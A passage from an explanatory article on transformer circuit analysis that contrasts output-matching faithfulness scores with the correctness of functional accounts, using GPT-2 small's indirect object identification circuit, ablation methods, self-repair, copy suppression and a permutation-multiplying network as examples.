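# Output-matching faithfulness and mechanistic correctness in transformer circuit analysis

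## What does a circuit explanation claim, and which part does faithfulness measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, using the network's weights and the numbers (activations) that pass between its parts while it runs. Researchers often present their findings as a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out a given behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right one of two names.

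Papers that present a circuit usually include a functional account, which describes what each component computes and how the parts combine, and a faithfulness score. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's outputs once the researchers have switched off everything outside it. The score evaluates the list of components, though readers easily take it as a score for the functional account.

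### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe as a shared communication channel. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output back. Leaving out a normalisation step, a layer with input h does this:

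h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and the keys determines how much weight each position gets. The head then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An explanation of a head has to cover both where it attends, which the query and key matrices determine, and what it copies, which the value and output matrices determine.

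Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. They project the position's vector onto a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, apply a nonlinear function to each one, and project the result back down. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, and the length of the activation along that direction indicates how strongly some concept is present. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a working hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to it.

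Each component takes in the sum of all earlier outputs, so we can draw the model as a graph in which heads and MLP layers are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Researchers choose how fine to make the nodes, which in published circuits range from whole layers to single features.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like this one:

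"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, occurs twice. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, and its examples come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The measure is the logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate token before turning scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

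A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implement this procedure. Their account follows the sentence roughly from left to right.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads supply the same signal less directly, using information about the first "John" that previous-token heads have copied onto the next word, "went". At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and write its signal into the queries of the name mover heads, which reduces the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers, also active at "to", attend to names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to into the output,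 which is mostly "Mary" because their attention to "John" has been reduced.

The remaining two classes fit the procedure less neatly. Negative name mover heads attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges against serious mistakes. Later work reinterpreted these heads as copy suppression heads, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses that term. Backup name mover heads do little name-moving in the normal run of the model. When the researchers disabled all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads now wrote the right name to the output. The team included eight of them in the circuit. They suspected that dropout, the random disabling of units during training,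 had produced the redundancy, but they left the question open.

### Switching components off

To ablate a component is to replace its activation with something uninformative, and there are several candidates for the something.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in the IOI work. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on one other input, usually a near copy of the original with a crucial detail changed.

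Mean and resample ablation both remove what varies across the reference inputs and leave what stays constant. For IOI, the reference sentences followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer. Replacing a head's output with its average over these sentences removes the information about which name the head is outputting, but can preserve the information that it is outputting a name.

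In activation patching, a closely related method, researchers run the model on the sentence above and save its activations. They then run it on a second sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and replace a single head's activation with the one saved from the first run. If the prediction shifts towards "Mary", that head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. The procedure is called an interchange intervention when researchers state beforehand what a given algorithm predicts for the swap and compare that prediction with the result. Path patching is a variant of activation patching that copies activations only along chosen connections. Wang and colleagues used it to trace their circuit backwards from the output.

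Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count patching as a kind of ablation and list six choices involved in testing a circuit. Besides the replacement value, these include whether to ablate a node, so that all later components receive the change, or a single edge, so that only one does. The IOI circuit's authors specified it by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. They also found that the scores of published circuits were highly sensitive to the method. They conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, which means that a faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the method that produced it.

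### The faithfulness score

Output-matching faithfulness, then, comes from keeping the circuit C, ablating everything outside it, and running the task. Let m be the task score (for IOI, the average logit difference), M the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. The normalised score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is the circuit's gain in score over the fully ablated model, divided by the full model's gain over the same baseline. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components which lower the right answer's score might reach 4.35, giving a faithfulness of 3.85 / 3.5 = 1.10. This looks better than a faithfulness of 1, but it means the circuit matches the full model less closely.

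Wang and colleagues used a simpler formula without the ∅ term. Their circuit's average logit difference fell short of the model's by 0.46 out of 3.56, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The two formulas agree when full ablation gives the two names equal logits, because m(∅) is then zero. There is no standard threshold for faithfulness. Tigges and colleagues, who searched for circuits automatically, chose the smallest one that reached 80% of the model's performance.

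In the IOI test, the researchers ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP layers, normalisation steps and embeddings working. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The claim that 26 heads suffice therefore means that they suffice when all the MLP layers are in place and the other heads supply their average output for the template. That is reasonable to test, but it falls well short of isolating the part of GPT-2 that does IOI.

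A faithful circuit can omit components that the model uses or include ones it doesn't use. Wang and colleagues added a criterion for each defect. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its components from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two with similar scores. It is minimal if removing any one of its components noticeably changes its score, at least after certain others have been removed.

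The IOI circuit did passably on minimality, with every head contributing at least 1% of the original logit difference under a suitable choice of other removals. It did worse on completeness. Removing random subsets, or one class of heads at a time, left circuit and model close together, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal drove them 3.09 apart, most of the original logit difference of 3.56. The researchers also tried a naive circuit that lacked the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they endorsed, so faithfulness alone would favor the naive circuit, although random and class-by-class removals exposed it as incomplete much more readily. Few later studies run the completeness test, according to Tigges and colleagues, because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation.

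### "These components suffice" and "this is what each one does"

The IOI paper makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that 26 attention heads are roughly enough to do the task. The second is that some of these heads detect duplicates, some suppress attention to the subject, and some copy a name.

Swapping the labels "duplicate-token" and "S-inhibition" throughout the paper would make its functional account false. The faithfulness score would still be 87%, because the formula takes a set of components as input, not their descriptions. The completeness and minimality scores would also stay the same, since they too depend only on which heads are in the set.

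Support for the second claim has to come from other experiments, and Wang and colleagues ran several. To compute a copy score for each name mover head, they took the residual stream at each name token after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the matrix that governs what the head writes, and converted the result to scores over the vocabulary. They then checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

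Patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences tested whether these heads signal the identity of the repeated name or its position. They signal both, but position has the larger effect. Swapping the two names in the opening clause inverts the position information and leaves the identity information correct. This took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Keeping the positions and replacing the names with random ones lowered it only to 2.45. Inverting both kinds of information lowered it to −3.16.

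They also derived a prediction about the intact model. If GPT-2 small distinguishes the two people by which name is repeated, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control with an extra mention of the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover. The result still provides a kind of evidence about the mechanism that the 87% could not.

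Other roles have less evidence behind them. The paper shows that the duplicate-token heads attend to earlier occurrences of the same token, including in random text. The researchers say they lacked time to check whether the attention weights act as a detector of matching tokens and whether the heads copy positional information. Earlier work had described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit they supply a pointer to a position, and the researchers did not investigate how. They also do not claim to understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers contribute. The circuit includes the heads with thinly supported roles on the same terms as the name movers, and the faithfulness score does not reflect the difference in evidence.

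The two claims are easily confused in the literature. Tigges and colleagues write that circuits provide "complete explanations for a model's mechanisms" because they run from a model's inputs to its outputs, and that the causal test of faithfulness makes them more reliable. Such a circuit does give an unbroken path, but what each component does with the information passing along it is a separate question. In practice, Tigges and colleagues use separate metrics to check whether a given head behaves as an induction head or a name mover.

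### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Part of the confusion comes from the word "faithfulness". Miller and colleagues point out that in the wider literature on explaining language models, a faithful explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. Circuit researchers adopted the term but use it for how closely a circuit's outputs match the full model's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, for which they cite the IOI work, holds when the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness holds when the explanation also matches the model's internal mechanisms step by step, so matching outputs are not enough if different algorithms produce them. Formally, an explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model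 M, over a data distribution D, to the extent that the intermediate activations E gives at each layer closely match those of M on inputs from D.

In IOI, for example, "output the name that occurs only once" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on every sentence in the standard data set, so comparing outputs on that data cannot distinguish them. Their intermediate steps differ, since only the first involves detecting a repetition. Their outputs also differ on the sentences in which both names occur twice, where the first rule gives no answer and the second still gives "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in about three quarters of those cases, far below its usual rate but far above what one would expect if it relied only on duplicate detection, so neither rule, as stated, seems to describe exactly what the model does.

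Output-matching faithfulness is the behavioural notion applied to a circuit. Mechanistic correctness, the agreement between a functional account and the steps the intact model carries out, is close to the explanatory notion. The formal definition is awkward to apply directly because a functional account in words doesn't provide activation vectors to compare with the model's. "This head signals a duplicate" must first be restated as a claim about which part of which activation encodes the signal.

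Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also not fully consistent about what has to match. The definition compares values on ordinary inputs, but later in the paper they add a stronger requirement, that the causal structure of the explanation be faithful to that of the model at every stage. A model might store the position of the first "John" in some part of its activations that no later component uses. An explanation that treated this position as a step in the computation could match the recorded values on every sentence and still be wrong about how the model reaches its answer. Changing the stored position and checking whether the answer changes would test this.

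## How can a circuit match the outputs when the account of its parts is wrong?

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when the account of what its parts do is wrong, for several unrelated reasons. The simplest is that the account isn't used to calculate the score. The others involve the choice of test inputs, averaging, and the effects of ablation on the rest of the network.

### The score does not depend on the labels

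Miller and colleagues write the ablated model as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside C

M is the full model, C is the circuit, x is the input, and ã is the replacement value. The "do" means the experimenter sets the activation instead of letting the model compute it. The formula has no term for what a component does, so swapping the labels of two components in the IOI account would leave its 87% score unchanged.

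A network with two hidden units shows how much two sets of labels can differ. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

On (0,0) both hidden units are 0, and so is y. On (0,1) and (1,0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so y is 1. On (1,1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so y is 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

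If the circuit is the whole network, its faithfulness is perfect because there is nothing left to ablate. Two accounts of this circuit agree that h2 detects a pair of ones (AND) but disagree about h1. In account A, h1 counts the ones, and the output is the count minus twice the AND. In account B, h1 computes OR, and the output is 1 when OR is true and AND is false. Both give the right answer on all four inputs. Most people would probably write down B, since it is the textbook way to build XOR. The activations also partly support B, because h1 is positive exactly when at least one input is 1, so a classifier trained to read OR from h1 would succeed every time.

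An interchange intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we run the network on (0,1) and save h1, which is 1, then run it on (1,1) with that saved value in place of the usual 2. h2 is still 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1. Account A predicts this output, but Account B predicts 0, because OR is true of the first input and AND is true of the second. The difference never shows in ordinary runs, because h2 is 1 only when h1 is 2.

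There are 16 ways to copy h1 from one input into a run on another (or the same) input. Ten of them produce a pair of hidden values that also occurs in ordinary runs, and there A and B agree. The other six produce these pairs:

| h1 | h2 | Network's output | Account A | Account B | Network's output, thresholded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
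| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts any output above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0. With this threshold, the network agrees with B on every swap, so B passes the test it had just failed. Swapping h2 instead produces the same pairs and therefore the same result. Circuit researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to compare logits or only the top-ranked token. Whether B is wrong depends partly on what it is meant to describe, since it is correct about the thresholded behaviour under every swap but false about the arithmetic that produces y. Small networks can admit many more than two rival accounts, which affects what an interchange test can establish.

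### Two roles that coincide on the data

Suppose someone tests the same network on only (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). Then h2 is always 0, and h1 equals the number of ones, the OR and the XOR of the inputs. A circuit containing only h1, with h2 fixed at its average of zero, reproduces every output. Interchange interventions don't distinguish these three descriptions of h1, because they can only swap in values that the test inputs produce. Adding (1,1) to the data fixes this.

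*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) illustrates the extreme case of a single input with a ten-edge circuit whose function is far from the model's but happens to match it at the tested point. The paper defends faithfulness in general, arguing that adding edges should bring the circuit's function as a whole closer to the model's. That seems right as a tendency, but researchers can check it only on the inputs in their data sets, which are narrow by design.

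The backup name movers in the IOI circuit, named for taking over when the main name movers were ablated, are a real example. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran the model on more general text and found instances of these heads moving names with nothing ablated. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers sit in earlier layers and usually act on it first. If so, the backup heads compute ordinary name-moving, and "backup" describes their behavior on one family of sentences. Rushing and Nanda don't say how common these instances are, so this is not a full account of the heads. Later work has also corrected the stated roles of components in other published circuits.

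### Averages that hide opposite errors

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 6 on one and 2 on the other. Both average 4, so the circuit's faithfulness calculated from the averages is 100%. But its faithfulness is 150% on the first prompt and 50% on the second, so it doesn't match the model's logit difference on either.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts. With the ablation method fixed, the percentage of the logit difference recovered could vary by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are presumably prompts on which the full model's logit difference, the denominator of the percentage, is close to zero. The score also depends on how it is averaged.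 Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before computing the percentage, and the score is substantially higher if one computes a percentage for each prompt and averages those.

Sentences that mention the subject first ("John and Mary... John") scored consistently higher than sentences that mention the indirect object first. This suggests that the full model relies on something outside the circuit that differs between the two orders. A functional account that treats both orders alike would leave this out, and a single average would hide the difference in scores.

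Errors can also cancel within one prompt. A circuit may match the model's score even though it omits both a head that pushes toward the right answer and one that pushes against it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) acknowledges that high faithfulness can come from leaving out components that work against the answer. It tries to avoid this by selecting circuit components by the size of their effect, regardless of sign. It is less certain that the search found all the important components when a circuit from one task is scored on another.

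### Self-repair: the network changes when a part is missing

Later components often change their output when an earlier one stops working, and make up part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If no later component reacted, removing the head would change that logit by exactly the change in the direct effect, so

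self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δ means the value after ablation minus the value before. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be a general explanation of the backup behaviour that Wang and colleagues saw.

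McGrath and colleagues also give two toy models in which ablation has no effect. Both have an input u, an early component x that copies it, and an output y = x + f, where f is a later component. In the first, f = −x, so the later component cancels the early one and y is always 0. In the second, f is 0 as long as x equals u and becomes u if anything disturbs x, so y equals u whether x is intact or set to zero. Setting x to zero changes the output in neither model, and it would also have no effect if x were irrelevant. Someone who looks only at the effect of removing x cannot distinguish these three mechanisms.

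Real networks show partial versions of both toy examples, along with a third effect that has little to do with how the model solves its task. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller factor leaves the remaining components larger than before. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but now suspect that many observed cases are side effects of pushing the network into states that no input produces. Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

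Researchers disagree about what self-repair implies about a component's role. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the compensating heads as dormant backups. On their IOI prompts, too, removing the three name movers did little damage (0.28 out of a logit difference of 2.57), but removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if each component is examined separately in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates every head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.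 The figure fell to 40% when the name movers were replaced by other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of these name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing wakes up. In their view the compensating component has been pushing against the signal all along, and ablation removes the thing it was pushing against. To test this they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They set an important early component to a dose λ, where +1 is its normal value, −1 its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 the midpoint. They then measured how much a later component r contributed to the model's answer. A component that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then rise. One that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line:

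E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

The intercept own_r is the later component's contribution when the signal is neutral. The slope γ_r measures how strongly the component responds to the signal, and a negative slope means the component opposes it. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit; seven followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal. They concede that another smooth curve might also fit the intermediate doses.

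In one study, components were chosen from the weights alone because each one promotes or suppresses words for truth or falsity in the output. Some were inert in normal operation, and others pushed against the model's verdict. A label can therefore correctly describe what such a component writes and still be wrong about how it affects the answer.

Both readings may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads (which fetch information from earlier in the text), one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small open model. Backup heads then contributed more, while copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the token the model is about to predict, almost stopped suppressing. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed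 less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The two kinds of head therefore seem to react to different things, at least in this model.

Self-repair interferes less with identifying which components matter than with describing what they do. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis only requires deciding whether a component matters, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Repair is also usually incomplete, so important heads can still be identified, though borderline ones may be misclassified. These points don't justify labelling a head by what it does after other heads are removed, because that label describes its role in the altered network rather than in the one that normally runs.

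### Ablation changes the inputs of the parts that stay

A faithfulness test replaces the outputs of everything outside the circuit, and the components inside compute from the altered input. For example, a name mover head in the IOI circuit reads a residual stream that dozens of other heads have written to. When the test replaces the outputs of heads outside the circuit with an average or with their outputs on another sentence, the name mover's queries and keys can change, and it may attend somewhere it wouldn't in the intact model. The circuit may then reach the right output by steps the intact model doesn't take.

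Miller and colleagues measured how much the IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and the version closest to Wang and colleagues' specification of the circuit had a median score well above 100%. Using values from another sentence instead of mean values lowered the score.

They also show why a circuit can depend on the replacement value, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so patching in the edge's value from another input changes nothing and the edge seems dispensable. But setting the value to zero in the same model destroys the position information, which makes the edge seem essential.

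Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, take this further and ask whether the altered inputs lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits. They call the alteration context distortion. For each circuit S they compute two numbers. The first is faithfulness on 100 validation prompts,

F(S) = −(average KL divergence from the model's output distribution to the circuit's)

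KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, so a higher F means a closer match. Q(S) is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts, with resample ablation outside the circuit. For one task, Q is instead how often the answer is correct. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with the higher Q has the lower F. We compare only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit might do better merely because it keeps more of the model.

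They began with published circuits for four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. They also used ten small models built to contain known circuits. They made candidates of equal size without a search algorithm by swapping some of each circuit's edges or heads for others outside it. Misranking occurred on all 14 tasks under resample ablation, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3% of candidate pairs. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when F used zero ablation. In the Greater-Than pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the better F had a Q about 25 percentage points lower on average.

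They then compared circuits that automated methods had found for the four tasks with published circuits. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of each edge from gradients, ACDC prunes edges one by one, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. Each pair in the comparison came from the same method and the same task. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked, by the kind of ablation used to compute F:

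| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The main result is the range of 13.2% to 24.4% under resample ablation. Most of these 959 reversals are small. The median difference in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs differed by 5 points or more. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three different replacement sentences, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Some of these pairs might well switch order on another sample of prompts.

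Whether context distortion explains the resample column is also less clear than the paper suggests. In that column, F and Q both come from circuits running under resample ablation, so both reflect distorted inputs. F and Q use different prompts and measure different things, and Geng and colleagues note that a tiny shift in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger shift elsewhere leaves it unchanged. Two other scores, based on logit and probability differences, gave similar overall rates, so KL divergence is not the only cause. The mean and zero columns are better evidence, because the circuits and their Q values stay fixed and only the replacement values used to compute F change.

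Geng and colleagues tested context distortion most directly by undoing some of it. They selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits, including some from the ten constructed models and some that compared a discovered circuit with the known one. In each pair, Q had to differ by at least 0.5 points, and F had to favour the circuit with the lower Q on both the validation and the new prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signal on the same prompt at some of the excluded connections. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, ranging from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success if F then favoured the circuit with the higher Q on both sets of prompts.

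The researchers succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases a selection at the 5% level was enough, and the typical successful one restored 17 connections, all leading into a single component. This shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside both of them. It is hard to say how much more it shows, because some successes could have occurred by chance in 50 attempts and the researchers ran no matched random controls. They also acknowledge that a restored signal may give the circuit information it could not have computed itself.

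Q, the measure used throughout, scores behaviour on new prompts with the rest of the network still under resample ablation. Geng and colleagues state that a circuit could match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Neither Q nor F depends on how the heads are labelled, so a circuit could score higher than others on both even if every one of its heads were described wrongly.

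## In which studied circuits did the stated role of a component need correcting?

One well-documented correction was to the stated role of an attention head in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Two others involved small networks trained on arithmetic. Researchers can run such networks on every possible input and still disagree about what the networks compute.

A revised account may have been false, or it may have been true but incomplete or less detailed. In the XOR network with two hidden units, "h1 computes OR" is false as a description of h1's values, because h1 is 2 when both inputs are 1. "h1 is zero only when both inputs are zero" is true but incomplete, because it isn't enough to work out the network's output. "The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1" is true at a coarser level, and it fits any XOR network whatever its hidden units do. A false account needs replacing, an incomplete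 one needs additions, and a coarser one can be kept alongside a more detailed one. Accounts in words are often vague enough that people can disagree about which of these applies.

### The negative name movers

The IOI circuit has two negative name mover heads, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and 11.10. Wang and colleagues based their account of these heads, including the guess that they hedge against mistakes, entirely on sentences built from the IOI templates.

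McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training text. They concluded that the head's main role is to attend back to a token that has appeared in the text and lower its logit when earlier layers predict it again, whether or not the token is a name. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and head 10.7 lowers its logit, which helps the right answer, "war". In IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has appeared before, so the head suppresses it.

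Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. Suppose the head attends to a single earlier token. Its value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream, and the model's unembedding matrix turns that into a change in every token's logit. Multiplying the matrices together gives a square table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary:

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

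W_E is the embedding matrix, and MLP0 is the first MLP layer, whose output McDougall and colleagues treat as a token's effective embedding. W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, and W_U is the unembedding. Each column gives the effect on all the logits when the head attends to one token, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column.

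A second table describes where the head attends:

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

W_QK combines the query and key matrices. The query is the direction in the residual stream that raises a given token's logit, which stands in for a model that is predicting that token. Each row of the resulting matrix shows how strongly the head would attend to every possible earlier token. In 95.72% of rows the largest entry was on the diagonal, meaning that the head would attend most to the token the model is predicting. But GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so the head might instead be attending to tokens that resemble the current one. The researchers checked this by using effective embeddings for both query and key, and the diagonal then stood out much less.

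To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression covers, they deleted everything else the head does. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept the output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect removed)

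where D is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes.

This percentage resembles a faithfulness score, but it depends on the functional account, which determines what the researchers keep. If they had kept only the suppression of names, the figure would presumably have been much lower.

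The new account is incomplete. The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most but not all of its effect on the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly. When they restricted the head's queries to the directions that encode predicted tokens, they recovered less of its effect, so the head also responds to something else in the residual stream.

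Wang and colleagues' description of head 10.7 on IOI sentences still holds, but it was incomplete, and misleading mainly in the name it gave the head. Their guess about hedging remains one of several hypotheses about why such heads form. Head 10.7 does make the model less overconfident, but this could be a by-product of suppressing copies. Earlier researchers, also using a narrow test, had described "anti-copying" heads in large models, which lower the score of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. Head 10.7 ranked above every other head that McDougall and colleagues compared, both on a test of this behaviour and on copy suppression in IOI.

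Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair in IOI. The negative heads normally suppress the name movers' prediction, so when researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress and reduce the right answer's score by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later heads to the two negative heads. Much of the rest comes from the backup heads. The name movers' output normally draws the backup heads' attention away from the name, and without that output they attend to the name more and copy it.

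A faithfulness score could not have revealed any of this, because it does not depend on the labels. Testing the label on IOI sentences alone would not have revealed it either, because in those sentences the predicted token that has already appeared is always a name.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row gives another permutation, called their product. Under this operation, the 120 permutations form the group S5. Several teams have trained networks with one hidden layer to pick the product xy from the 120 candidates, given permutations x and y. The networks learn to do this almost perfectly.

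*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). On this account, the embeddings turn the inputs x and y into ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the hidden layer multiplies these to get ρ(xy). For each candidate answer z, the output layer then computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). When z is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace.

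The evidence for Chughtai and colleagues' account seemed strong. In the network they examined most closely, two of S5's few irreducible representations (those that don't split into smaller ones) explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Test loss fell by 70% when they used only that part of the logits. The same two representations accounted for almost everything in the embeddings. Chughtai and colleagues also reported that they could extract ρ(xy) from the hidden layer, and that deleting what their account treats as noise did no harm.

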